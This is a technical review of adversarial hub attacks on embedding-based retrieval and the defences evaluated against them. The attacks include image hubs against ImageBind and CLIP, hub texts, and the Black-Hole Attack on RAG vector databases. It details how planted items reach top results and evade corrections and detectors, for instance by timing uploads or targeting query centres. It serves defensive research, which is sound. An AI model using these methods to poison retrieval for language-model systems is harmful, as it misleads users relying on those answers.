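Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of a query-bank correction against adversarial hubs. They repeated their oblivious MS COCO attack on ImageBind against querybank normalisation, using Bogolin and colleagues' dynamic inverted softmax with default settings. This rule corrects a search only if the top raw result is in the activation set, which holds the images that rank first for at least one bank query. The system recomputed the correction after every insertion, so it compared each hub with the bank before anyone searched.

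### The universal hub

| Item measured | Correction | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | None | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| The hub | Querybank normalisation | 0.0% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 699.9 |
| Relevant image | None | 10.9% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 2.9 |
| Relevant image | Querybank normalisation | 49.7% | 74.1% | 82.6% | 2.0 |

The correction removed the hub from first place entirely and restored R@1 for relevant images to the 49.7% shown in the table, slightly above the original 48.4%. With no hub in the gallery, querybank normalisation raised R@1 to 49.9%, so the hub lowered the corrected system's R@1 by only 0.2 points. Defences borrowed from image classification reduce retrieval accuracy far more. Zhang and colleagues found that common input transformations, such as JPEG compression and blurring, lowered R@1 by an average of 14.1% across their models.

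The hub never ranked first, yet oddly it still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions. In nearly all of these cases it was in positions 2 to 5, and it was in positions 6 to 10 for only 0.7% of all captions. A correction that merely lowered the hub's score would be expected to spread it more evenly across the ranks.

The switch in the dynamic rule probably explains this. Whenever the hub has the highest raw similarity, the correction applies because the hub also ranks first for most bank queries. The hub then falls hundreds of places. When another image has the highest raw similarity and ranks first for no bank query, the search keeps the raw scores and the hub stays just below the top. Without a correction, the hub was in positions 2 to 5 for 13.0% of captions, close to the 11.5% that remained.

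The hub makes such cases more common. Suppose the bank held 5,000 captions, the size Bogolin and colleagues used in their comparisons (Zhang and colleagues don't state theirs). The hub would rank first for about 4,250 of them, so only the other 750 could add other images to the activation set. Most images would then be outside it, and a search that ranked one of them first would go uncorrected.

If this explanation is right, the plain inverted softmax, which corrects every search, should remove most of the remaining 12.2%. A rule that applies the correction when any of the top ten raw results is in the activation set should do the same. Either change would also lose some of the switch's protection against an unsuitable bank.

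### Concept-specific hubs

For the word-based hubs, Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to pick 100 distinctive words for visible things from the test captions, leaving out words such as "of" and "play". For the cluster-based hubs, they grouped the caption embeddings with the k-means algorithm. A cluster can hold captions about mountain climbing and camping that share no distinctive word.

These are the results before and after querybank normalisation:

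| Hub | Captions searched | R@1 | R@10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Target captions | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% | 50.8 → 55.5 |
| Word-based | All captions | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.7% → 0.3% | 912 → 1,379 |
| Cluster-based | Target captions | 100.0% → 95.3% | 100.0% → 99.0% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Cluster-based | All captions | 8.6% → 0.1% | 18.4% → 7.6% | 24 → 4,016 |

The cluster-based hubs remained almost fully effective. The word-based hubs lost a fifth of their first places, but they were already weak. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average vector is not especially close to any of them. The hub therefore ranks first only by small margins, which a modest penalty can reverse.

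The last row of the table shows that the correction can make a cluster-based hub harder to detect. Before the correction, the hub ranked first for about 2,150 captions, most of them unrelated to its subject, and an operator counting first places would have noticed it. Afterwards it ranked first for about 25, roughly the size of its own cluster. The strongest natural hub in this gallery ranks first for 102. The correction removed the appearances for unrelated captions, which would have exposed the hub, and left the ones the attacker wanted. An operator looking for such hubs should therefore count neighbours on the raw similarities as well as in the corrected results.

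The attacker in this experiment had an advantage. Each hub was built from the same captions on which Zhang and colleagues then measured it, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what users will type. A separate experiment, without a correction, built concept-specific hubs from other collections and tested them on MS COCO captions about the same subject:

| Source of the attacker's captions | Word-based hub, R@1 | Cluster-based hub, R@1 |
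|---|---|---|
| Bird descriptions | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| Sound descriptions | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Video descriptions | 67.1% | 91.1% |

The word-based figures vary greatly from word to word and can't be compared directly with those from the main experiment, which used different words. The cluster-based figures give clearer evidence that an attacker who knows the subject but not the users' captions can still take first place for most searches on it. The attacker sometimes doesn't need to know the exact embedding model either, since cluster-based hubs made with ImageBind also ranked first for all their target captions in OpenCLIP, a related model. None of these hubs was tested against a correction. Hubs built from guessed captions probably have smaller leads, so querybank normalisation may lower them more than it lowered the hubs in the main test.

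### Whether a better bank would help

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the target queries did not match the bank. This might suggest that the bank lacked captions on the subject and that adding some would solve the problem.

The cluster-based results don't fit that reading well. Over all captions, the hubs' average median rank fell from 24 to 4,016 in a gallery of 5,001 images. For the average to fall that far, at least 60% of the hubs must have had median ranks in the bottom half of the gallery. The bank had therefore detected most of these hubs, and the correction penalised them heavily. They still ranked first for their own captions because their lead there was larger than the penalty.

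Too small a share of the bank's captions concerned the subject. In the earlier example of a concept-specific hub, the inverted softmax at β = 20 needed that share to be about 0.7%, seven times a typical cluster's share. A defender who knew the target could add captions up to that level, and the hub would probably fall in the rankings.

The defender doesn't know the target, though, so the bank would have to cover every subject. At 0.7% each, it has room for about 140 subjects, while this collection has 1,000 clusters. A larger bank has the same limit, because each subject still needs 0.7% of it. A higher β looks more promising. At β = 50, the same example needed such a small share that one or two suitable captions could be enough.

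Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a bank rich in target captions or for a different β. They have released their code, so both experiments should be easy to run. One could add captions from the target cluster to the bank a few at a time, record the hub's R@1 after each addition, and repeat this at several values of β. If the hub stayed near 95% throughout, its lead would have to be larger than the invented figures assume. The added captions should be different from those used to measure the hub's R@1, since reusing them would make the defence look more effective than it is.

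### The faster correction

Zhang and colleagues also tested the universal hubs against a correction they describe as more than 100 times faster. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues' paper for it, so this is nearest neighbour normalisation. The hubs' R@1 was 3.3% and R@10 was 45.2%, compared with 0.0% and 12.2% under querybank normalisation.

The formulas suggest that the hub stayed in the top ten so often because nearest neighbour normalisation averages only an item's k highest similarities to the bank. An ordinary photo of a common scene may have k good matches in a large bank, which would make its penalty nearly as large as the hub's. The inverted softmax sums over the whole bank, so a hub that matches all 5,000 queries gets a far larger total than a photo that matches 16.

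The next table illustrates this with average similarities measured in ImageBind: 0.311 for a caption and its own photo, 0.392 for a caption and the hub, and 0.014 for a caption and a random photo. The calculation assumes a bank of 5,000 captions, where each photo has a similarity of 0.25 with 16 captions and 0.014 with the rest. Nearest neighbour normalisation uses k = 16 and a weight of 0.75, and the inverted softmax, in logarithmic form, uses β = 20.

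| Item | Raw similarity | Nearest neighbour normalisation | Inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right photo | 0.311 | 0.124 | −0.144 |
| Universal hub | 0.392 | 0.098 | −0.426 |
| Unrelated photo | 0.014 | −0.174 | −0.441 |

Both corrections put the right photo first. The hub comes a close second under nearest neighbour normalisation, far ahead of the unrelated photos, but does hardly better than an unrelated photo under the inverted softmax. This matches the experiment, where nearest neighbour normalisation, the faster correction, mostly kept the hub out of first place but left it in the top ten for nearly half of the captions.

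Zhang and colleagues don't give the weight or the k they used for this comparison, so the 45.2% describes a single, unspecified configuration. A higher weight would lower the hub further. So would a larger k, because each ordinary photo's average would then include more of its poor matches. The 45.2% would still be a serious failure for a system that passes ten results to a language model, since the planted item would be among the model's sources in almost half of all searches.

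### Periodic and immediate recomputation

All these results assume that the system recomputes the correction whenever someone adds an image, which Zhang and colleagues call the diligent defence. Under their lazy defence, the system recomputes only at intervals and has no protection against a new hub until the next update. Until then, the hub is not in the activation set, and its stored similarities to the bank are all zero.

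They tested only the diligent version, but their formula shows what would happen in the meantime. If the hub has the highest raw similarity, the top result is outside the activation set, so the rule leaves the scores unchanged and the hub ranks first, as it would without a defence. If a known image in the set has the highest raw similarity, the correction applies, and the hub benefits from having no penalty. In the example above, it would score −0.034, against −0.144 for the right photo. A new hub could therefore rank first for more captions during this period than the 85.1% it reached with no correction.

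With weekly updates, an attacker who uploads a picture just after an update has nearly seven days before the next one. The attacker could also delete the picture before each update and upload a slightly different copy afterwards, so that the system never measures the hub.

Zhang and colleagues think immediate recomputation would take too much computing in a large system, because the bank may need millions or billions of queries and the gallery changes constantly. This seems too pessimistic for new uploads, because with the inverted softmax the system only has to compare the new image with the bank. For a bank of a million captions and vectors of 1,024 numbers, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second. To keep the activation set up to date, the system can store the highest similarity for each bank query and check whether the new image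 exceeds any of them.

The system can then hold every upload back from search until it has a penalty. A bank of a billion captions would make this harder, since its vectors alone would take about 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. But very large banks are needed only to catch hubs on rare subjects. A universal hub attracts nearly every caption, so a random sample of a few hundred is enough to detect it.

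### Moving images and text closer together

While querybank normalisation changes scores, another approach changes the vectors so that images and text no longer occupy separate regions. The modality gap is the distance between these regions, usually measured between the average image vector and the average text vector. A wide gap is associated with the loose matches between captions and photos that hubs depend on.

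Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, described single images that score higher on many captions than the right pictures do. Their method repeatedly raises the image's similarity to whichever target caption it currently matches worst, until its similarity to all of them is high. Zhang and colleagues' later attack instead aims at the average caption.

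They built such images for 25 randomly chosen classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacked a version of CLIP. One method started from random noise and followed the gradient. A second altered an existing photograph by at most 15 colour levels. A third, which needed no access to the model's weights, used an evolutionary search over pictures that an image generator's decoder could produce.

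As a defence, they moved every image vector x and every text vector t towards each other:

x′ = x − λg and t′ = t + λg, where g = (average image vector) − (average text vector)

They chose λ = 0.25, which halves the gap, because it largely preserved the model's accuracy. They measured success by the share of correct images that the fooling image outscored, using the validation images of the 25 target classes.

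| How the attacker found the image | Original model | Old image, shifted model | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, starting from noise | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient, starting from a photo | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The last column is the fairer test, and there the shift roughly halved the attack's success. The attack failed almost completely in the middle column, but those images were aimed at positions from before the shift. Freiberger and colleagues see the result as strong evidence that the modality gap is closely related to the vulnerability, though the vulnerability remains when half the gap is gone.

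The damage the new images would do in a search depends on the gallery. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a fooling image that outscores 45% of them would still have around 28 correct images above it and would miss the top ten. On MS COCO, where each caption has one matching photo, a fooling image that outscored the matching photo for 45% of captions would rank at or near the top in a large share of searches.

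### Why the shift acts as a hubness correction

The shift was not designed to reduce hubs, but its effect on a ranking is close to the common form of the other corrections. Write m_image and m_text for the two average vectors. If the system ranks by dot product, the new score for an image x is

x · t + λ (x · m_image − x · m_text) + terms that are the same for every image

The correction subtracts λ times the image's average similarity to text from its score and adds λ times its average similarity to other images. The subtraction penalises an image altered to be similar to captions in general. If the image has also moved away from ordinary images, the addition is smaller too.

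With ImageBind's averages and λ = 0.25, the right photo's score rises from 0.311 to about 0.381, because the photo is much more similar to other images (0.292 on average) than to random captions (0.014). If the hub were still as similar to other images as an ordinary photo is, its score would fall from 0.392 to 0.367, just below the right photo's. If its average similarity to other images were only 0.1, its score would fall to 0.319. Freiberger and colleagues found that one of their altered photographs had a similarity of only 0.29 to the original, which suggests that such images do move far from their originals. The calculation leaves out the rescaling of the shifted vectors to length 1, which can change the ranking when scores are close.

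The bonus favours items near the centre of their own kind, so a strong shift can turn them into new hubs. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied this in image classification with CLIP, where the picture is the query and the system picks the most similar class label. Across ten image datasets, the gap shrank steadily as they increased the shift, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. At λ = 0.5, which closes the gap completely before rescaling, accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than with no shift.

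The errors were concentrated on a few labels. At the worst setting for each collection, a total of 33,804 pictures that CLIP had classified correctly changed to wrong labels, and the five most common wrong labels in a collection accounted for 67% of them on average. Sato and colleagues could partly predict these labels from each label's bias under the shift, which is its average similarity to text minus its average similarity to images. This bias had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of pictures assigned to the label. When they subtracted the bias from the scores, predictions became less concentrated in every collection, and most collections recovered part of the lost accuracy.

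CSLS also reduced the average loss, but only from 15.1 to 7.4 points. The hubs that an excessive shift creates therefore partly survive a standard hubness correction, even though no attacker is involved.

Centring each side separately avoided the problem. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the labels, accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points in any collection, however far they had shifted the vectors beforehand. Without centring, it varied by an average of 18.5 points. Both a full shift and separate centring close the gap, so the size of the gap can't be causing the harm. The two methods differ in how much they raise or lower each item's score. Separate centring subtracts an item's average similarity to the other side and adds nothing for similarity to its own.

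However, centring sometimes lowered accuracy. On the unshifted model, the change ranged from −4.2 points on a collection of flower images to +4.1 points on satellite images.

Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification but say that reducing the gap may well benefit retrieval. *TowerBridge* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It tested another way of bridging the gap on 21 CLIP models and found fewer natural hubs in all of them. On MS COCO, it counted the original model's most popular 5% of images as hubs, and the median share of failed caption searches that landed on one of them fell from 28.1% to 18.7%. The experiment did not include an attacker.

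With ImageBind's averages, the formulas predict that separate centring lowers a manufactured universal hub's score from 0.392 to 0 and the right photo's only from 0.311 to 0.297, which leaves the hub level with unrelated photos. But subtracting a plain average does little against a hub aimed at one cluster, as the earlier comparison of bank shares showed. Freiberger and colleagues' images targeted 25 unrelated classes and also outscored most correct images in the other 975, so they were nearly universal. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether closing the gap would stop a hub aimed at a single subject.

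### Hub texts

In a search from images to captions, the planted item is a text, and altering it is harder because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* solves this in three steps:

1. Average the vectors of a sample of images.
2. Train a language model to turn text vectors back into text, use it to generate 4,096 candidates from the average, and keep the best one.
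3. Replace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, trying the whole vocabulary in each position, and keep the changes that most increase the average similarity to the images.

For one CLIP model, the last step made 382 replacements in a 23-token text and took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. The resulting text begins "today color photo" and continues with meaningless fragments. Its average similarity to MS COCO images is about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for human-written captions.

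Adding this text to the MS COCO captions reduced the share of images whose top result was a correct caption from 50.5% to 44.2%. Adding a randomly chosen caption had no effect. In three of the other four models tested, the share fell by between 4.6 and 7.5 percentage points. In the remaining model, which had the best results before the attack, it fell from 70.4% to 41.1%.

These losses are mostly much smaller than the one from an image hub. The hub text outscored a human caption in 78.6% of comparisons, but to rank first it has to outscore all five correct captions and thousands of others, which probably explains part of the difference.

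An attacker can also plant many copies of the hub text. With 1,000 copies in the gallery, the share of correct captions found in the top 1,000 results fell from 99.0% to 52.2%, because the copies pushed out every correct caption they outscored.

The main experiments in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* don't include a hubness correction. The inverted softmax should work as well against this hub text as it does against universal image hubs, provided the bank consists of images, which are now the queries. The text attracts nearly all of them, so its score would be close to the minimum that the fixed total allows. Adding copies of the text wouldn't help the attacker, because the formula scores each item separately and gives every copy the same penalty. Centring should also help, because as the search improved the hub text, its vector moved from the region of ordinary texts towards the centre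 of the images, where separate centring subtracts the most.

*One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* proposes filtering out the hub text with a language model, which could flag it because its words are so improbable together. Checking every stored text this way takes a lot of computation and may also remove genuine texts full of technical terms or new words. Filtering for nonsense would not catch Zhang and colleagues' image hubs, which can carry a readable advertisement. Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the traces that their method leaves in photographs, and it told altered from unaltered pictures with 99% accuracy. They trained and tested it on images from the same attack, so that figure doesn't show how well it would detect a different attack.

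## Planted vectors in text databases: rescoring against removal

An attacker who can write vectors into a text database doesn't need the gradient steps that produced the image hubs. The Black-Hole Attack, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026 and have since revised, plants vectors at the centres of the stored data. They tested it against two kinds of defence, rescoring and removal. Rescoring, which includes all the hubness corrections, keeps every item and changes the ranking. Removal uses similar measurements to find and delete items that attract too many queries.

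### The Black-Hole Attack

In the basic form of the attack, the attacker has a copy of the database and takes four steps:

1. Divide the stored vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm.
2. Average the vectors in each cluster to find its centre.
3. Plant new vectors around each centre, in proportion to the size of the cluster, adding a little random noise to each.
4. Attach harmful text to the planted vectors.

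The planted vectors make up 1% of the database. Most clusters hold between 500 and 1,000 vectors, so each of these receives about five to ten planted ones, enough to fill much of a top-ten result list. In the terms used for image hubs, the planted vectors are concept-specific hubs, and there are thousands of them. MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, has nearly 9 million entries, so 1% of it is almost 90,000 vectors.

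With Contriever and exact search, MO@10 is 77.0% on HotpotQA, 54.9% on MS MARCO and 52.9% on Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search questions with passages that answer them. Planting 50% more vectors raises these figures by less than half a point, because extra copies at a centre can't outrank documents closer to the query than the centre. Planting a tenth of the original number lowers them to 41%, 15% and 17%.

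The attacker needs a copy of only part of the database. One tenth of HotpotQA was enough for an MO@10 of 61.9%. Size alone doesn't protect a database, since MO@10 was 64.0% on a version of MS MARCO with 138 million documents.

Li and colleagues also attacked the database behind LongRAG, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. LongRAG's F1 score, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that require several facts.

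### Why a centre is closer than any stored vector

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a typical stored vector is closer to the average of all the vectors than to any other stored vector. This is because a vector's average squared distance from the stored vectors equals its squared distance from their average plus V, the total variance of the data. A typical vector's squared distance from the average is about V, so its average squared distance from the other vectors is about 2V.

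Another stored vector can therefore beat the centre only by being unusually close. A larger database gives more chances of this, so the theorem needs conditions that keep such luck rare:

- The vectors follow a normal distribution.
- The effective dimension is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors. It equals the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the main directions of the data. If all 768 directions vary equally, it is 768, and if only one varies, it is 1.
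- No single direction dominates, so the total variance is many times the variance in the most variable direction.

Li and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions using the variances of real 768-dimensional text embeddings. Their figures give an effective dimension of about 589 and a total variance 129 times the largest single variance. For a million vectors, the theorem then guarantees with at least 90% probability that a given vector's squared distance to the centre is below 1.70 and its squared distance to every other vector is above 1.83.

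Because the same formula depends on the database's size only through its logarithm, it would allow about 1.6 billion vectors before the guarantee failed. With real text, the guarantee fails at a much smaller size. In HotpotQA embeddings from three models, measured by Euclidean distance, the overall centre was closer than any stored vector for only 39 to 66% of vectors once the database held 100,000. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a larger database filling the space more densely. But the formula already accounts for size, so the assumption that vectors are normally distributed is a more likely cause. Text collections contain many passages about the same person or event, and their vectors are much closer together than random draws would be.

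This is why the attack uses cluster centres. When Li and colleagues divided the same embeddings into clusters of about 100 vectors, the nearest neighbour was the vector's own cluster centre for more than 84% of vectors with Euclidean distance and more than 74% with cosine similarity. The results were almost the same for queries that had not been used to compute the centres.

The effect also depends on the kind of embedding. On three older collections of 96- to 128-dimensional vectors, which don't come from transformer models, the attack reached an MO@10 of just 11 to 26%.

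### Three corrections against planted vectors

Li and colleagues tested z-score normalisation, CL2 (centring followed by rescaling to length 1) and noHub, which rearranges the whole data set on a sphere. All three change the vectors, and none uses a query bank. The table gives MO@10 and R@10, with Contriever and exact search:

| Collection | Z-scores: MO@10, R@10 | CL2: MO@10, R@10 | noHub: MO@10, R@10 |
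|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.1%, 85.8% | 1.7%, 58.7% | 0.7%, 5.5% |
| MS MARCO | 65.4%, 89.7% | 12.3%, 76.7% | 13.9%, 11.4% |
| NQ | 68.7%, 87.5% | 10.0%, 66.8% | 47.3%, 10.4% |

In the first version of their work, Li and colleagues defined R@10 unusually, as the share of a query's ten nearest neighbours, found by exact search in the clean database, that the system still returns. An uncorrected exact search therefore scores 100% even if its results are poor. The R@10 values in the table must come from searches without planted vectors, because MO@10 and R@10 add up to more than 100% for z-scores. That would be impossible if both came from the same searches, since a place taken by a planted vector can't also hold an original neighbour.

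CL2 therefore replaced between 23% and 41% of the original results. Li and colleagues conclude that every correction forces a difficult choice between security and useful retrieval, but their figures can't establish this for CL2 because a changed result isn't necessarily a worse one. CSLS also changes results, and in image search its changes mostly helped. All three collections have labelled answers, so a test could measure how many relevant passages CL2 finds in a clean database.

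The results for noHub are less ambiguous, since it replaced about nine results in ten. A search that returned random items would have an MO@10 of about 1% on HotpotQA, because planted vectors make up about 1% of the database, and noHub's was only slightly lower at 0.7%. On NQ, noHub lost most of the original results and still gave nearly half the places to planted vectors.

### Whether z-scores made the attack worse

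Compared with the undefended results, z-score normalisation seems to have helped the attacker on all three collections. But the comparison may be wrong, because Li and colleagues give the model and the type of search for these tests and not the version of the attack. They have published three sets of undefended results that could serve as the baseline:

| MO@10 | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
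| Undefended, planted at centres of stored vectors | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| Undefended, planted at centres of public queries | 93.4% | 39.0% | 81.5% |
| Undefended, first version (samples of 100,000 vectors) | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| With z-scores | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% |

The figures are consistent only in the first version, where z-scores lower MO@10 by 11 to 15 points on every collection. The corrected figures may therefore be left over from that version. An appendix to the revised work still quotes some of the first version's other results.

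The high R@10 is another reason to doubt that z-scores made the attack worse. Standardising each vector by its own coordinates, one common form of the method, removes only one of 768 directions and leaves most neighbours unchanged. Such a small change could hardly raise MO@10 on NQ by 16 points. It would also do little to stop the attack, because the centre of a cluster stays its centre.

CL2 does more because it removes what all the texts have in common. Suppose the average similarity between two documents is 0.4 across the whole database and 0.5 within a cluster. A typical query on the cluster's subject then has a similarity of √0.5, or 0.71, to a vector planted at the cluster's centre, and any document with a lower similarity ranks below the planted vector. Subtracting the database's average vector and rescaling changes a document's similarity from s to (s − 0.4)/0.6, and the planted vector's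 from 0.71 to √(0.1/0.6), or 0.41. A document now needs an original similarity of only 0.64 to outrank the planted vector.

The gain is much smaller in a tighter cluster. If the cluster's documents have an average similarity of 0.7, centring lowers the threshold only from 0.84 to 0.82.

The first version of the attack divided each sample of 100,000 vectors into 100 clusters, so each cluster covered 1% of the collection and was probably loose. The revised attack uses clusters of 500 to 1,000 vectors in databases of millions, where each cluster covers a far narrower subject. If the CL2 results come from the first version, they may overstate how well CL2 would work against the revised attack.

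Li and colleagues didn't test CSLS, the inverted softmax or nearest neighbour normalisation. The survival condition suggests that a small query bank would miss many of the planted vectors. Nearly 9 million passages in clusters of 500 to 1,000 is roughly 9,000 to 18,000 clusters, so a bank of 5,000 queries would average less than one per cluster. Planted vectors in clusters without a query would receive only a mild penalty and keep their lead.

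### Deleting vectors that appear too often

The other defence that Li and colleagues built is a hit-count filter, which deletes suspicious vectors before anyone searches:

1. Divide the stored vectors into clusters and choose 0.1% of each cluster at random, or at least one vector, as probes.
2. Search the database with every probe.
3. Count how many probes retrieve each stored vector. This is its hit count, a form of k-occurrence.
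4. Take the median of all the hit counts above zero, and delete every vector whose count is more than twice the median.

The median excludes zero counts because most vectors never appear in any probe's results. If the median is 1, the filter deletes every vector that three or more probes retrieve.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on the attack described above and on a version in which the attacker cannot access the database. This attacker gathers queries from public collections, clusters them and plants vectors at the cluster centres.

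| Collection | Planted at centres of stored vectors: MO@10 | Planted at centres of public queries: MO@10 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| NQ | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The filter did about as well as CL2 against vectors at the centres of stored data, and it changed the results of ordinary searches much less. Its R@10, defined as before, was between 94.5% and 96.3%, so it replaced about one result in 20. With an approximate index, the probe searches finished in 17 seconds or less, compared with up to seven hours for exact search.

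The filter did poorly against the attacker who had never seen the database. It barely weakened the attack on HotpotQA and left most of the attack on NQ in place.

### The gap between queries and documents

The filter failed because questions and documents lie in somewhat different parts of the embedding space. A question such as "Who founded the company?" is closer in form to other questions than to the passage that answers it. An embedding model brings the question and the passage together but doesn't erase the difference. Li and colleagues' filter uses documents as probes, so it measures how strongly a vector attracts documents rather than the questions users send.

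Invented similarities for a single subject show how a planted vector can attract one and not the other. Suppose the attacker plants it at the centre of the questions on that subject:

| Search starts from | Similarity to the best stored document | Similarity to the planted vector |
|---|---|---|
| A user's question | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A stored document used as a probe | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The planted vector ranks first for the question and well down the list for the probe. There are no stored documents in the question's region, so few documents can outrank a vector planted there. The probe has other documents around it, which rank above the planted vector. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for why their hubs are weak against image queries.

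This also explains how an attacker who can't see the database can do better than one who has a full copy. Aiming at public queries gave a higher MO@10 than aiming at the stored vectors on HotpotQA and NQ, but a lower one on MS MARCO. In the version with 138 million documents, where the attacker's public queries included 4 million from an English-language web search log, it was again higher, at 81.5% compared with 64.0%. The advantage probably depends on having enough queries like those that users send.

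The hit-count filter in effect uses a gallery bank, which can't replace a query bank for either removal or rescoring. Li and colleagues report results only for probes taken from the database. Using real or public queries as probes would measure how strongly a vector attracts queries rather than other database entries. This would be a natural next test, since the defender can download the same public collections as the attacker.

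SeCon-RAG, a defence that deletes stored vectors too close to cluster centres, showed a similar pattern. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors planted at the centres of documents but only 13.5% of those planted at the centres of queries.

TrustRAG, another defence, filters each query's results instead of the whole database. It splits the top ten into two groups and discards the denser one, on the assumption that planted items resemble one another. It flagged 73.7% of the vectors planted at document centres and 58.3% of those planted at query centres, so it was less sensitive to where the attacker put them. But the average top ten on HotpotQA contained 7.7 planted results, and about two of those would remain after filtering, alongside only the one to three clean documents that Li and colleagues say survive.

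Embedding all the stored texts again removes planted vectors more directly. A Black-Hole vector doesn't match the text attached to it, so the new embedding replaces it with an ordinary vector. Li and colleagues agree that re-embedding with a new model would work, but reject it as too expensive to do often. For 138 million documents, they estimate that it would take more than 10 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, or cost $166 to $1,079 through OpenAI's embedding service.

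That seems affordable for an organisation with a database of this size. The owner could also use the same model and check each imported vector only once, ideally when it arrives. Neither check would catch a text whose true embedding is a hub, like those attackers have built for CLIP.

### Cisco's Adversarial Hubness Detector

Cisco released a detector in February 2026 that combines hit counts with several other signals. Habler and colleagues describe it as a scanner for vector databases. It runs a large number of test searches and gives every item a suspicion score, which is a weighted sum of these signals:

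- Hit rate (weight 1.0): how often the item appears in the results, with more credit for high positions and close matches.
- Subject-specific hit rate (0.5): the same measure, calculated separately for queries on each subject.
- Cross-modal hits (0.5): how often the item appears for queries of another kind, such as an image that appears for text queries.
- Cluster spread (0.3): how evenly the item's appearances are distributed over unrelated groups of queries.
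- Stability (0.2): how many of its appearances remain after the scanner adds random noise to the queries.

The scanner expresses the hit rate as a z-score, but with the median in place of the average and the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their own median) in place of the standard deviation. It uses these because a strong hub inflates the average and the standard deviation, which makes the hub harder to detect. Suppose five items have hit counts of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40. The last is only 2 standard deviations above the average of 10.4, but it is 37 median absolute deviations above the median of 3.

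Habler and colleagues tested the detector on hubs built with a method adapted from Zhang and colleagues. They planted ten universal hubs among about 5,000 food photographs, ten among about 5,000 MS COCO images, and five among about 5,000 financial texts. They then ranked all items by suspicion score and assumed that an operator would review only a top share of the list, called the alert budget.

If the operator flagged 0.2% of items, or about ten, they would find nine of the ten hubs in each image collection. Flagging 0.4% would find all ten, but half the alerts would be false. In the financial texts, the five top-ranked items were the five hubs.

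The tests included too few hubs to show much about the value of each signal. The food photographs had only ten, so each hub changes the result by ten percentage points. At a budget of 0.2%, the hit rate alone found eight, adding cluster spread raised this to ten, and the full set of signals found nine.

#### Hubs aimed at one subject

Cluster spread helps only against universal hubs, whose average spread was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject. To test how far more popular items could mask these targeted hubs, Habler and colleagues placed ten of the hubs in a gallery with 15 harmless items that attracted queries of every kind. A scan of the whole gallery, limited to ten alerts, found none of the targeted hubs because the harmless items took all ten places.

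The targeted hubs were just below, with an AUC of 0.995, so each outscored 99.5% of the other items on average. In a gallery of 5,000, that leaves about 25 items above a typical hub, and an operator who reviewed 40 or 50 items would probably have found most of the hubs. In a gallery of a million, the same AUC would leave about 5,000 items above each hub.

When Habler and colleagues ran the scan using only queries on the targeted subject, it found all ten hubs. An operator who doesn't know which subject was targeted would have to scan every subject. The food collection has 101 kinds of dish, so ten alerts for each could mean reviewing up to 1,010 of its 5,010 items.

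#### Larger databases and more planted items

To see how many false alarms to expect, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. The top 0.1% of scores started at 5.0 and none reached 10, while the planted hubs in their earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17. They suggest investigating any item that scores above 10.

The planted hubs' scores come from much smaller galleries of different material, which weakens this comparison. The scale of the scores may also change with gallery size. If the scan again used 10,000 test searches with 20 results each, at most 200,000 of the million passages could appear in any results. The median hit count and the median absolute deviation would then both be zero, so the z-score would need a different divisor. Li and colleagues' filter avoids half of this problem by ignoring zeros when it takes the median. A better test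 would plant hubs among the million passages and scan again.

The hit rate also works less well when there are many planted items, because they shift what counts as normal. Across five collections, its AUC was 1.00 when planted items made up 2% of the gallery or less. At 10%, it ranged from 1.00 for MS COCO to 0.76 for a collection of computer code.

The Black-Hole Attack's planted vectors make up 1% of the database. This is within the range where the hit rate separated planted items perfectly, but these vectors behave differently from the hubs in those tests. Each attracts queries from one neighbourhood and shares them with several near-copies. The alert budget would also be too small, because an operator who reviews 0.2% of the database can find at most about a fifth of the planted vectors.

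Habler and colleagues also tested hubs built by averaging the embeddings of diverse documents, which is closer to Li and colleagues' method. Noise in the queries changed the hit counts of these hubs by up to 68%, compared with less than 4% for hubs made with gradients. Habler and colleagues credit the stability signal with catching the averaged hubs. This is puzzling because, as they describe it, the signal adds suspicion when an item's hit count stays high under noise, so an unstable hub should look less suspicious.

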